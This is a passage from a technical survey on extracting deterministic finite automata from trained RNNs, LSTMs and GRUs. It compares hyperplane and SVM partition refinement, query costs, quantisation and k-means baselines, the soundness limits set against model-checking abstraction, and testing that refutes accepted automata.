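Weiss and colleagues noted that other classifiers might work as well as the Gaussian SVM, but did not try any. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026) replaced the SVM with a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

Their split needs no training. Given two states h₁ and h₂ that must be separated, it computes

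z = h₂ − h₁, m = (h₁ + h₂)/2, b = −z·m

and assigns each state h in the cell to a side according to the sign of d(h) = z·h + b. The boundary passes through the midpoint m at right angles to the line from h₁ to h₂.

For example, let h₁ = (0.2, 0.8) and h₂ = (0.8, 0.4). Then z = (0.6, −0.4), m = (0.5, 0.6), and b = −(0.30 − 0.24) = −0.06. For a state (x, y), the rule is d = 0.6x − 0.4y − 0.06. This gives −0.26 for h₁ and +0.26 for h₂, so the two states are on opposite sides of the boundary and equally far from it.

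If only one earlier hidden state fell in the cell, the Gaussian SVM gives the same boundary. Its two weights are then equal and b is zero, so F(x) = 0 wherever x is equally similar to h₁ and h₂. These points are equally far from both states, so they form the hyperplane that passes through the midpoint of the segment between them and is perpendicular to it.

The methods differ once more hidden states have reached the cell. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) had also reached it earlier, with the same hypothesis state as h₁. The hyperplane gives this point d = 0.54 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.44, which puts it on h₂'s side, so separating it from h₂ will take another split. An SVM with Weiss and colleagues' settings would draw a closed curve around h₂ and leave both earlier states outside. In their search, the hyperplane would also force a restart here, because one earlier state has changed cells. But the hyperplane always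 separates the two hidden states it starts from, provided they differ, so it cannot fail as the SVM did in the example with three close points.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also split a cell when it contains a network state h′ whose label differs from the cell's. They place the hyperplane between h′ and the mean of the other states in the cell. Unless h′ equals that mean, this separates h′ from at least one of the other states, because if they were all on h′'s side of the hyperplane, their mean would be too. The split therefore meets the relaxed form of the first requirement.

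Their pseudocode differs from their text on which states to separate at a partition conflict. In the text, these are the states the network reaches after reading w₁ and w₂, as in the original method. In the pseudocode, they are the states it reaches after reading each word followed by the separating suffix. These states may not share a cell, because the pseudocode checks only that the partition gives the two longer words the same label.

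### The test on 27 languages

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested their method on 27 regular languages. Seven were the Tomita grammars, small languages over {0, 1} that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1982. The other 20 included the set of strings that contain 0101 and the set of strings that end in 0. For each language they trained one LSTM and one GRU, each with a single layer of 16 hidden units, and limited each extraction to 10 seconds.

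They also changed the search. The search described earlier expands each cell once, so with 12 cells and two letters it handles at most 25 queue entries per pass. Their equivalence query instead goes through the possible words one by one, up to the maximum length in the training data. That maximum was 15 letters for two-letter alphabets and 10 for three-letter ones, which makes 65,535 and 88,573 words, counting the empty word.

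The program runs the network on each word in the list and compares the network's labels with the hypothesis's. If it gets through the whole list, it will find every error the hypothesis makes on those words, even if the partition has only one cell. The partition is therefore much less important than in Weiss and colleagues' search, where a badly placed boundary can hide a counterexample.

Accuracy was the share of all words up to the same maximum length on which the extracted automaton and the network agreed. To the two decimals reported, it was 100% for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. Any run that had checked the full list would have scored 100% however it split its cells. Most runs ended at the time limit, and separate stopping rules could end others early, so some of the agreement may be on words the query had not reached. But no test word was longer than 15 letters, and the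 networks had trained on words from the same range. Weiss and colleagues tested their automata on random words of up to 1,000 letters, a much harder test of whether an automaton has captured the network's general behaviour.

An extracted automaton can also match its network without matching the target language. For the fifth Tomita grammar, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, both extracted automata matched their networks fully, but the networks classified only 83% of words correctly.

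The two LSTM failures were more serious than any of the four GRU failures, in which the extracted DFA agreed with the network on 90% to 99% of words. One LSTM had learned, with 99% accuracy, to recognize strings with a 1 in the fifth position from the end. A DFA for this language needs 32 states to remember the last five letters. The extraction stopped at a DFA with 28 states, which agreed with the LSTM on 68% of words. The partition had only 17 cells. An abstraction equivalent to a minimal hypothesis needs at least one cell for each state, so this one could not have been equivalent to the 28-state hypothesis, and the original search would not have accepted that hypothesis.

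The other LSTM had failed to learn its target language, the words made up of at least three 0s followed by an even number of 1s. The automaton agreed with the LSTM on 94% of words, but this figure is misleading because the LSTM rejects most words. The reported precision of 0.94 and F1 score of 0.19 imply that the automaton accepts only about 11% of the words that the LSTM accepts.

### Timing against the SVM

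To compare the two kinds of split, Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran the same program with an SVM in place of the hyperplane. They do not state which kernel or which value of C they used. Total running times are hard to compare, because 18 of the 27 LSTM extractions with hyperplanes and 22 of those with SVMs ran until the limit. The authors therefore also recorded when each run made its last refinement or found its last counterexample. The medians in this table come from their figures for each language:

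| Last refinement or counterexample | LSTMs | GRUs |
|---|---|---|
| Median time with hyperplanes | 0.98 s | 1.74 s |
| Median time with SVMs | 1.74 s | 3.47 s |
| Languages where the hyperplane run was later | 4 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| p-value for the difference | 0.004 | 0.042 |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and does not assume they are normally distributed. Hyperplanes were faster overall, and the evidence is stronger for the LSTMs.

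There were large exceptions, in which the last change came later with hyperplanes than with SVMs. In the LSTM run for strings whose third symbol is 0, it came after 5.85 seconds with hyperplanes and 0.44 seconds with SVMs. For the GRU trained on the language "bc\*b or ac\*a" (any number of c's between two b's or two a's), the times were 9.33 and 4.56 seconds. The last change also came more than three seconds later with hyperplanes for the GRU trained on strings containing 101. Some of the other exceptions were slight, such as 4.24 seconds against 4.07 for the LSTM trained on the seventh Tomita grammar.

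If the last change came early, the extraction may have found the right automaton, or it may have stopped finding errors in a wrong one. The study gives accuracies and cell counts only for the hyperplane runs, so readers cannot tell which happened in the SVM runs.

The word-by-word query also limits what these times can show about the original method. Splitting with a hyperplane should be faster than splitting with an SVM in any search, because a hyperplane takes a few vector operations and an SVM has to be trained. But in Weiss and colleagues' search, the position of a boundary determines which states the program expands, how often it restarts, and which errors it misses. A faster split could therefore increase the total time if it led to more restarts. Wickramasinghe and colleagues did not test hyperplanes in that search.

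The choice of search may well matter more than the choice of split. Weiss and colleagues used SVMs and the cell-by-cell search on GRUs with 50 hidden units, and extracted and accepted the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars in under a second each. With hyperplanes and the word-by-word query, extraction reached the 10-second limit on six of the seven Tomita GRUs, although these had only 16 hidden units. The hardware and training differed, so the comparison is rough.

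### Starting from clusters

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tried starting with several cells instead of one. They grouped the LSTMs' hidden states with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters around k centres, and made each cluster a cell. They chose k with the elbow method, which finds the number of clusters beyond which adding more doesn't make them much tighter. This gave between two and five starting cells.

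The extracted automata were as accurate as before. Judging by the cell counts for the 27 LSTMs, the total number of splits fell from 183 to 124. But the extractions were no faster overall (p = 0.97), because computing the clusters took about as much time as it saved. For the first Tomita grammar (strings of only 1s), the total time rose from 0.23 to 1.86 seconds. For the fourth (strings without 000), the extraction finished in 2.88 seconds, whereas the version with one starting cell had reached the time limit.

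## How the coarseness of the partition affects the cost of a query

A partition with more cells gives the search more chances to find an error but takes longer to explore. The steps of the search imply an upper limit on this time.

### The cost of one pass

The search expands each cell at most once, so a pass that reaches k cells takes at most k|Σ| network steps. It also needs at most k|Σ| + 1 lookups, one to find the cell of the start state and one for each state that a step produces.

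The time a lookup takes depends on the depth of the decision tree. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, every path passes through 10 tests. If each split instead divided a cell created by the previous one, the tree would be a chain, and one lookup could take 1,023 tests. The tests would also be slow, because each SVM compares the state with stored states in every coordinate.

Weiss and colleagues avoid most of this with their larger first refinement. At the first partition conflict, the program takes the mean of the hidden states already found in the cell and finds the d coordinates in which the new state differs most from that mean. It cuts the whole state space along each of these coordinates, halfway between the mean and the new state. This gives a balanced tree with 2^d leaves, in which each test compares one coordinate with a threshold. All their main experiments used d = 10, which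 gives 1,024 cells. In the 2018 paper, they recommended values from about 7 to 10, or 128 to 1,024 cells.

### Restarts and conflicts

A query may need several passes, because a split can force the search to restart. If r splits each cause a restart, there are r + 1 passes, and each has one more cell to explore than the last. The total is at most

|Σ| · (k + (k + 1) + … + (k + r)) = |Σ| · (r + 1) · (k + r/2) network steps.

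With 1,024 cells, 10 letters and 7 splits, this comes to 10 × 8 × 1,027.5 = 82,200 steps. If the search can instead continue after every split, it expands each of the final 1,031 cells at most once, taking at most 10,310 steps. Restarting can therefore take about eight times as many steps here, so it matters whether a boundary moves only the new arrival to another cell.

The large first cut has a second benefit. By the same sum, the limit would be about 5.3 million steps if the search started from one cell and reached 1,031 cells through single splits, restarting after each one.

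Each partition conflict also needs extra runs of the network. If v earlier words reached the cell, the program tests v + 1 words, each followed by the separating suffix. It has stored the network state after each word, so it runs the network only on the suffix. A full pass produces about k|Σ| arrivals across k cells, or about |Σ| per cell on average. If 10 earlier words reached the cell and the hypothesis has ten states, the separating suffix has at most 8 letters, so the tests take at most 11 × 8 = 88 steps.

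However, the arrivals may not be spread evenly across the cells. With 1,024 cells, as many as 9,218 of the 10,241 arrivals could fall in a single cell, and testing them all could take about 74,000 steps. If the tests then lead to a split, the program also has to train an SVM on all those states. A very coarse partition does not have this problem, because with a single cell and 10 letters, a pass has only 11 arrivals.

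### Why most queries stop early

These limits are for a pass that explores every cell it can reach, but a pass ends at its first conflict unless the search can continue after a split. If the hypothesis is badly wrong, the first conflict may come after a few words.

Suppose the hypothesis misclassifies a two-letter word that the search puts in its queue. With 10 letters, there are 111 words of at most two letters, and breadth-first order places them before any longer word. The search therefore expands at most 110 cells before it checks the misclassified word, which takes up to 1,100 network steps, compared with 10,240 for a full pass over 1,024 cells. A partition conflict may end the pass sooner, because the search detects it when a network state arrives in a cell.

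The search has to explore every reachable cell only when it accepts the hypothesis. An extraction that ends in acceptance therefore includes at least one full exploration. A method with a fixed partition always explores every reachable cell, because it has no hypothesis to compare with the abstraction during construction. It also cannot merge equivalent states until the abstraction is complete.

### Fixed partitions on the same networks

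Weiss and colleagues measured the difference on 180 networks. They generated 30 random minimal DFAs: ten with 5 states and 3 letters, ten with 5 states and 5 letters, and ten with 10 states and 3 letters. For each DFA they trained three GRUs and three LSTMs, all with two layers, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. They then extracted automata from every network in three ways:

- **Refinement** is their own method, with a limit of 30 seconds.
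- **Quantisation** is Omlin and Giles's grid with q = 2, which cuts every dimension in two. It had a limit of 500 seconds.
- **k-means** groups the network states reached by 5,000 prefixes from the training data. The program tried k = 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 31, built an automaton from each clustering, and kept the one that best matched the network on a test set. It had no time limit.

The table gives the results for a hidden size of 100. Each row is an average over ten networks, and the accuracy and coverage figures are for random words of 1,000 letters. Accuracy means agreement with the network.

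| Network and target DFA | Refinement: time, accuracy | Quantisation: states, coverage | k-means: time, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 5 states, 3 letters | 3 s, 100% | 49,203, 100% | 25 s, 100% |
| GRU, 5 states, 5 letters | 7 s, 100% | 60,089, 41% | 29 s, 100% |
| GRU, 10 states, 3 letters | 14 s, 100% | 103,488, 6% | 27 s, 94% |
| LSTM, 5 states, 3 letters | 4 s, 100% | 40,088, 100% | 70 s, 81% |
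| LSTM, 5 states, 5 letters | 13 s, 100% | 47,873, 79% | 84 s, 82% |
| LSTM, 10 states, 3 letters | 21 s, 99% | 83,402, 2% | 63 s, 74% |

Refinement did worst on the networks with a hidden size of 50 and ten-state targets. The LSTMs in this group reached only 91% accuracy on their test sets, and the GRUs only 94%. The automata that refinement produced agreed with these LSTMs on 88% of 1,000-letter words and with the GRUs on 92%.

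### Coverage and the accuracy of quantisation

Cutting every dimension in two keeps only one bit of information about each coordinate, but 50 coordinates still give 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Many of the quantisation runs could not explore all the reachable cells in 500 seconds, so their automata had missing transitions. Coverage, the share of test words for which an automaton has every transition it needs, fell towards zero for long words as the networks and languages became more complicated. At a hidden size of 500, the automata covered 21% of 1,000-letter words for LSTMs trained on five-state DFAs with three-letter alphabets, and none for the other groups.

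On the words they did cover, the automata were at least 94% accurate in every group. Weiss and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The grid may be fine enough to capture how the networks behave, or it may have so many cells that nearly every network state the search visited had a cell to itself. In the second case, the automaton only records the network's labels, so it must be right about the words it has recorded and cannot classify any others.

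The figures for the largest networks fit the second explanation. If no two words shared a cell, the automaton would be a tree with one state per word. With a three-letter alphabet, the tree needs 29,524 expanded states to cover all words of ten letters and 88,573 to cover all those of eleven. Quantisation produced an average of 64,720 states for LSTMs and 82,378 for GRUs in the networks with a hidden size of 500 and ten-state targets. A tree of either size would cover every ten-letter word and no 50-letter word, which is the coverage Weiss and colleagues report.

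This cannot explain every run. For five-state DFAs with 3 letters, networks with hidden sizes of 50 and 100 gave automata that covered all the 1,000-letter words and classified them correctly. Those automata must contain loops, so the grid had grouped states. They still had at least 16,000 states on average, though five would have been enough.

Shorter runs in the 2018 paper show that accuracy on covered words can be misleading. Weiss and colleagues ran quantisation for 50 seconds on three LSTMs with a hidden size of 50, and report 100% accuracy on ten-letter words with 0.03% coverage. They sampled 1,000 words of each length per network, so that coverage is one word out of 3,000. The same automata covered every five-letter word but classified only 74% of them correctly. Some of those errors may have come from cells that the search had reached but not yet expanded, since a cell has no label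 until the search expands it.

### Why k-means did worse on LSTMs

K-means clustering produces at most 31 cells, so the abstraction is quick to explore, but the cells may be too coarse. On GRUs trained on five-state DFAs, k-means matched refinement, with at least 99% accuracy at every hidden size and word length. On GRUs trained on ten-state DFAs, its accuracy on 1,000-letter words was 83%, 94% and 98% for hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. For LSTMs, it was 67%, 74% and 89%.

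Many of the LSTM automata were too small. When the targets had five states and five letters, the automata from LSTMs with a hidden size of 50 averaged 3.3 states after minimisation. The networks had learned their languages with 99% accuracy, so the clusters must have merged network states that behave differently.

The k-means runs also took longer than refinement in nearly every group, up to 290 seconds on average for the largest LSTMs. Most of this time went to reclustering the states for each value of k.

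Weiss and colleagues did not explain the gap between GRUs and LSTMs. The way their hidden states cluster may partly explain it. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) studied this clustering in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They trained 1,416 networks on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They then ran each network alongside the minimal DFA for its language and checked whether every cluster of hidden states corresponded to a single DFA state.

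With k-means, the clusters usually matched the DFA states closely only when k was at least four times the number of states. When k was eight times that number, the clusters matched perfectly for 58% of the networks. GRUs gave the clearest clusters of the four kinds of network tested.

By this standard, 31 clusters were too few for a ten-state DFA, which would need at least 40. But for a five-state DFA, 31 clusters is more than six per state, and k-means still did poorly on most LSTMs trained on DFAs of that size. The best automata for these LSTMs used 18 to 26 clusters on average, often fewer than the program allowed. A shortage of clusters therefore cannot fully explain the poor results, and the way LSTMs arrange their states probably contributes.

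Raising k further did not make the method accurate on harder languages. In the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 clusters on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, and the extracted automaton rejected every word. On networks trained on balanced parentheses, the best automata roughly matched the language up to three levels of nesting, but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

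High clustering scores can also mislead in the same way as high coverage. Mean shift, one of the algorithms Muškardin and colleagues tested, matched the DFA states perfectly for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks at its finest setting. But it sometimes made about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 hidden states, and a cluster with only one or two members will nearly always match a single DFA state.

### How much the later splits add

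Refinement is meant to avoid both problems by adding cells only where a conflict shows they are needed. The reported partition sizes suggest that this is only a small part of what happens.

Weiss and colleagues report partition sizes for one experiment, on 40 networks trained on DFAs with 10 states and 10 letters. The networks had learned poorly, with average test accuracies between 74% and 79%. Each network went through five separate extractions, with time limits from 50 to 1,000 seconds. The extractions did not converge, and the final partitions had between 1,029 and 1,035 cells, averaged over the ten networks in each group.

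The first refinement, with d = 10, made 1,024 cells. Each later split adds one more, so there were only about 5 to 11 later splits per extraction. The runs of 1,000 seconds ended with only two or three more cells than the runs of 50 seconds.

Most of the partition's resolution therefore came from the first cut, which resembles quantisation restricted to ten coordinates. A single conflict triggers that cut, and one boundary would resolve it. The other boundaries are based on a guess that the same coordinates will matter elsewhere. Weiss and colleagues guarantee that concrete input justifies every refinement, but this provides little justification for the 1,024 cells created by the first cut, though it applies fully to the later splits.

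After minimisation, the abstractions had between 157 and 522 states and agreed with these networks on only 61% to 70% of words. Searching the partition was still fast, with equivalence queries taking less than 1.5 seconds on average. L* used most of the remaining time to rebuild its hypothesis.

The papers give no partition sizes for networks that had learned their languages well. Extractions from these networks usually needed fewer counterexamples, so they may have needed even fewer splits.

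### When a few cells are enough

The number of cells needed depends on how the network arranges its states. If all the network states in each cell get the same labels after every continuation, the abstraction is equivalent to the network, whichever state the search expands in each cell. The smallest such partition has one cell for each state of the minimal DFA, if the boundaries can follow the groups of equivalent states. This is easier when training has brought equivalent states together than when it has left them scattered.

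*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that methods that extract automata from recorded runs of a network also depend on this. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how it comes about. They trained a simple recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all binary strings of up to 10 symbols to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. At each stage of training they extracted an automaton, treating almost identical hidden states as one state.

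The automaton first grew into a tree, with a separate state for every training string. Once the network fitted the training data, states began to merge until the automaton was finite and had loops. At that point the network became accurate on strings far longer than any in its training data.

Their explanation is that the network's output changes smoothly with its hidden state. If two nearby states need the same outputs, moving one towards the other can reduce the error. From a simplified model of two such states, they derived two conditions for a merger. The states must require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and

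C < N · G^(n − m).

Here m is the length of the shorter of the two strings that lead to the states, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G measures how much one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between states, and is below 1 when the initial weights are small. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design.

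Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so states reached by longer strings merge more easily. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, the right-hand side is 4N for strings of two symbols and 64N for strings of six. In the experiment, all 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every future output. Many other pairs also agreed but never merged, especially those reached by short strings. The final automaton therefore had many more states than the two it needed, although a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two.

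This fits Muškardin and colleagues' finding that k-means needs several times as many clusters as the DFA has states. It also matters for breadth-first search, which starts with short words, for which merging is least complete. But equivalent states need not coincide to share a cell. For the odd-or-even task, two cells are enough if the boundary between them separates the two kinds of state.

The change from one kind of network to the other was abrupt. With too little training data or initial weights that were too large, the network kept its tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. With more data and smaller initial weights, it classified them all correctly. In a network that keeps its tree, states that should be equivalent respond differently to long continuations, so an accurate partition has to separate them. The poorly trained networks in Weiss and colleagues' experiment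 may have been of this kind, which would explain why a partition of about a thousand cells described them so badly. Van Rossem and Saxe also found mergers on random regular languages, but they did not test GRUs or LSTMs.

Training can also encourage states to stay close together. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) extracts transducers, which are automata that rewrite one string as another. During training, it penalises weights that stretch the distances between hidden states. It then groups the states with k-means and splits any cluster with conflicting transitions, using an SVM or a similar classifier, much as Weiss and colleagues do.

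For inflecting words in Cebuano, this produced a transducer with 280 states. Linguistics students had built one by hand with 30 states and the same accuracy on test words, 86.5%. Ginn and colleagues had already merged equivalent states, so the larger transducer's remaining states differ on at least some inputs, but the extra distinctions did not improve its accuracy over the handmade one.

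## Why a coarse partition can accept a wrong automaton

The search accepts a hypothesis once it has explored every cell it can reach without finding a conflict. The hypothesis is then equivalent to the abstraction, but not necessarily to the network, because the search took each cell's transitions from a single network state, and other states in the same cell may lead to different cells.

In the earlier example of a one-letter network, reading the letter *a* maps the cell from 0.5 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 0.7, which overlaps both cells. The abstraction records only a transition from this cell back to itself, because the search computed the transition from the state 1.

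The hypothesis and the abstraction are also likely to be wrong about the same words. L* and the breadth-first search both start with the empty word and the one-letter words. Weiss and colleagues point out that early in an extraction both automata reflect only how the network classifies very short words. Agreement between the automata is therefore weak evidence about longer words.

### How model checking avoids this

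The method resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues group the states of a design into fewer abstract states and check a property on the smaller model. If the check fails for a reason that does not apply to the real design, they split an abstract state and try again.

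Their abstract model has a transition from group a to group b whenever any state in a has a transition to any state in b. If α(x) is the group of state x, and R is the design's transition relation, the rule is:

a → b exactly when there are states x and y with α(x) = a, α(y) = b and R(x, y).

Every run of the design therefore has a matching run in the abstract model. If all runs of the abstract model satisfy a property, so do all runs of the design. Clarke and colleagues prove this for properties written in ACTL*, a logic whose formulas describe what must hold on every run. Their result assumes that the states in each group agree on the basic facts the formula mentions.

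The extra transitions can cause false alarms. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light with the states red, green and yellow. The property to check is that the light always turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The step from green to yellow becomes a loop from "go" to itself, so the abstract model has a run that stays in "go" forever, which the real light does not have. The program detects this by comparing the run with the real design, and it splits the abstract state where the two diverge.

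Model checking and automaton extraction both check a suspected counterexample against the real system, so neither reports a false one. In model checking, a partition that is too coarse adds transitions, which can only produce more suspected counterexamples, and each false one leads to a refinement. In automaton extraction, a coarse partition leaves transitions out. This can keep the search from finding a counterexample, so it may accept a wrong hypothesis and never refine the cell responsible.

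Model checking can provide the stronger guarantee for systems larger than toy examples. Clarke and colleagues applied their program to a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), which two earlier model checkers could not verify. The program found a subtle error after three refinements. But it had a complete description of a finite system, so it could compute the transitions of whole groups of states at once.

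### What a sound version would need

An equivalence query is sound if it accepts only hypotheses that match the network on every word. To be sound, the search would have to record, for each cell and letter, every cell that any network state in that cell could reach on that letter. It would follow all these transitions alongside the hypothesis. It could accept if, whenever it reached a cell together with a hypothesis state, all network states in the cell had the same label as the hypothesis state.

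The proof would be by induction on word length. The start state's cell and the hypothesis's initial state form the first pair. If the search has reached the pair for a word w, it also reaches the pair for w followed by any letter, because it follows every transition. The labels therefore match for every word.

It is hard to compute everywhere the network can go from a cell. An SVM gives a cell a curved boundary in a high-dimensional space. The cells from the first refinement have flat sides, but they are large because they limit only d coordinates. A bound on where the network can go from such a cell would probably include many cells, most of which the network never enters from there, and each could cause a false alarm.

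Smaller cells would give tighter bounds, but the partition would need far more cells. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) describes this problem in control engineering, where sound abstractions are common. For every pair of abstract state and input, the method computes a box that contains every state the system could reach next. The amount of data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

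Even very small cells may not be enough. In the one-letter network, a small deviation from the state 0 grows almost fivefold with every three letters. A state of 0.01 becomes about 0.05 after three letters, 0.23 after six and 0.95 after nine. The network rejects at 0.95, although it accepts the word of nine a's when it starts from 0. If one cell contains both 0 and 0.01, a sound search has to allow for both, so it would report an error in the correct three-state automaton. With a smaller interval around 0, the same error would appear after more letters.

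Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can decide whether a DFA and the cut-point language of a ReLU network with exact rational weights have any word in common. An equivalence query must solve this problem, because it has to determine whether the network accepts any word that the hypothesis rejects. For some networks, a sound query would therefore run forever or stop without an answer. Marzouk adds that a network may generalise well on a regular language even if the language it accepts is not regular. Every finite automaton then differs from the network on some word, so a sound query could never accept one.

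Weiss and colleagues left a guarantee to future work in both papers, and nobody appears to have built a sound version for automaton extraction. The closest work is *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), which builds an abstraction of a system whose equations are unknown. Each abstract state can have several successors, as in model checking. If all abstract paths from a state satisfy a property, the real system does too, but the labels are guaranteed only with a stated level of confidence.

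### The two safeguards

Weiss and colleagues recognised that their method could accept "very small but wrong" automata early in an extraction and added two measures against this.

The first safeguard is to check some extra words, such as the accepted word and the rejected word described earlier. For a network trained on email addresses, these were 0@m.com and the empty word. Without 0@m.com, the program could have accepted an automaton that rejects every word.

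For the Tomita grammars and the random DFAs, the extended version used random words instead. Before accepting a hypothesis, the program tested it on 100 words of 0 to 10 letters. If the hypothesis is wrong about a share p of such words, the chance that all 100 tests miss the error is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6% when p is 5% and 37% when p is 1%. The tests cannot find an error that affects only words of more than ten letters.

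The second safeguard is the large first refinement, usually with d = 10. It takes effect only after a partition conflict, so it depends on the first safeguard to rule out one-state hypotheses. Weiss and colleagues advise increasing d if extraction seems to have ended too soon.

### Extraction without the safeguards

Weiss and colleagues measured the effect of these safeguards by repeating the extractions from the 180 networks described earlier, this time with d = 1 and no random words. The table shows the averages for a hidden size of 100, with accuracy again measured on words of 1,000 letters.

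| Network and target DFA | With safeguards: counterexamples, states, accuracy | Without: counterexamples, states, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 5 states, 3 letters | 2.0, 5.0, 100% | 0, 2.0, 66% |
| GRU, 5 states, 5 letters | 2.4, 5.0, 100% | 0, 1.8, 74% |
| GRU, 10 states, 3 letters | 4.7, 23.3, 100% | 0, 1.7, 55% |
| LSTM, 5 states, 3 letters | 2.0, 5.0, 100% | 0.1, 2.1, 64% |
| LSTM, 5 states, 5 letters | 2.4, 6.6, 100% | 0, 1.8, 74% |
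| LSTM, 10 states, 3 letters | 4.6, 23.4, 99% | 0.3, 2.4, 57% |

Without the safeguards, at least 159 of the 180 extractions ended without a counterexample, so they returned L*'s first hypothesis. The averages imply 27 counterexamples in total, compared with 550 when the safeguards were in place.

The other hidden sizes gave similar results. Across all groups, accuracy on 1,000-letter words was between 55% and 74%. The automata averaged 1.7 to 2.5 states in every group except the LSTMs with a hidden size of 50 and ten-state targets, where they averaged 15.8. An average of 1.8 over ten automata means that at least two had a single state and gave every word the same label. Such an automaton scores at least 50% if that label is the more common one, so an accuracy of 55% is very poor.

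The experiment removed both safeguards at once, so it cannot show how much each contributes. A case from the 2018 paper suggests that the large first refinement is not always enough. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 54 networks with d = 10 and two supplied words. For one LSTM with hidden size 100, trained on a five-state language over three letters, the search accepted an automaton with only two states.

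The paper reports only the average accuracy for that network and two others, which was 93% on words of 1,000 letters. If the other two automata matched their networks perfectly, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on about 80% of the words. At that error rate, a sample of 100 random words would almost certainly have included one that the automaton misclassified.

### Automata that testing refuted

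Later tests found errors in automata that the search had accepted. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) also used L*, but answered equivalence queries by testing the network on words chosen using the hypothesis. Its main procedure, the random-W method, returns to states already in the hypothesis and explores new paths from them. It does not use the network's hidden states. Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

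The first comparison used seven networks, one for each Tomita grammar. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units and classified all its training and test words correctly. Refinement ran in Weiss and colleagues' original program, and every extraction had a 500-second limit.

| Tomita grammar | States in its minimal DFA | States found by refinement | States found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
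| 1 | 2 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 33 |

L* adds no unnecessary states, so an automaton smaller than the one found by testing cannot match the network. Refinement produced a smaller automaton than testing did for every grammar except the fourth, so all of those automata were wrong. The one for the sixth grammar was already very large, and the search probably ran out of time before accepting it. If so, refinement accepted six automata, and testing refuted five of them.

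For the first three grammars, the accepted automaton had as many states as the grammar. Muškardin attributes the extra states found by testing to words on which the networks had failed to generalise. The seventh grammar, however, needs five states, so the two-state automaton did not even describe the language the network had learned to classify, much like the two-state case in the 2018 paper.

In a second experiment, Muškardin and colleagues tried directly to refute an accepted automaton. They trained a network on words with balanced parentheses nested up to five levels deep, with letters allowed. The search found the counterexamples )) and (()) in under half a second and then accepted the next hypothesis. The thesis lists six words that refute this hypothesis, including ((ik()fa)) and (((uuldz)t)zc). The random-W method found each one in 0.4 to 5 seconds.

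A second testing procedure found six more, including `(()(()())()pu)` and the unbalanced `a((j)))e)(((`, each in 0.03 seconds or less. This procedure favours letters that move the hypothesis to a different state, which in this language are mostly parentheses.

Eleven of the twelve words are balanced and nested at least three levels deep. The accepted automaton therefore probably tracked only two levels, although the training data went to five. Weiss and colleagues' own extractions from networks trained on balanced parentheses reached eight levels, so the search does not always stop this early. Muškardin's account of the experiments does not give the value of d, and a larger value might have prevented some of the wrong acceptances. The researchers also chose the networks in the tables as typical examples from repeated runs.

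### What can be said for the method

A larger automaton shows that a smaller one is wrong, but not how often. In another experiment on the third Tomita grammar, Muškardin counted the tests needed to find a word on which the network disagrees with the grammar's correct five-state automaton, which refinement usually returns. The random-W method needed 1,428 tests. Testing words of 4 to 20 random letters took 33,929, which suggests that the network disagrees with the grammar on very few such words. If so, the five-state automaton is a good summary of the network and far easier to read than one with 3,945 states, but it is of little use for finding the network's rare failures.

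Most accepted automata also did well in Weiss and colleagues' tests. In 36 of the 54 extractions in the 2018 paper, the search accepted an automaton for exactly the language the network was trained on. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues say that acceptance does not guarantee equivalence but "does generally indicate strong similarity". Their evidence comes from tests on random words, which can easily miss rare errors.

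One network state can often represent its whole cell. If the states that the network actually reaches in a cell are nearly identical, it matters little which one the search expands. Omlin and Giles assumed that the states form tight clusters and that small changes in a network's state cause only small changes in the next state. The mergers that van Rossem and Saxe observed during training support the assumption about clusters.

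However, the clusters need not correspond to the states of the minimal DFA. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) proposes that a trained network's hidden states reflect a coarser grouping, in which several DFA states share a region. It tests this by merging DFA states step by step and measuring how accurately a decoder can identify the merged states from the network's hidden states. The decoder was more accurate with these groupings than with random ones. If DFA states share a region, a cell that looks like one tight cluster may contain states that need different transitions.

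Testing cannot prove equivalence either, but users can combine it with partition refinement. If a test word refutes an accepted automaton, the program can give that word to L* as a counterexample and resume the search with the existing partition. The extended version already does this with 100 random words, and tests guided by the hypothesis could replace them.

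## Which counterexamples the search finds, compared with random sampling

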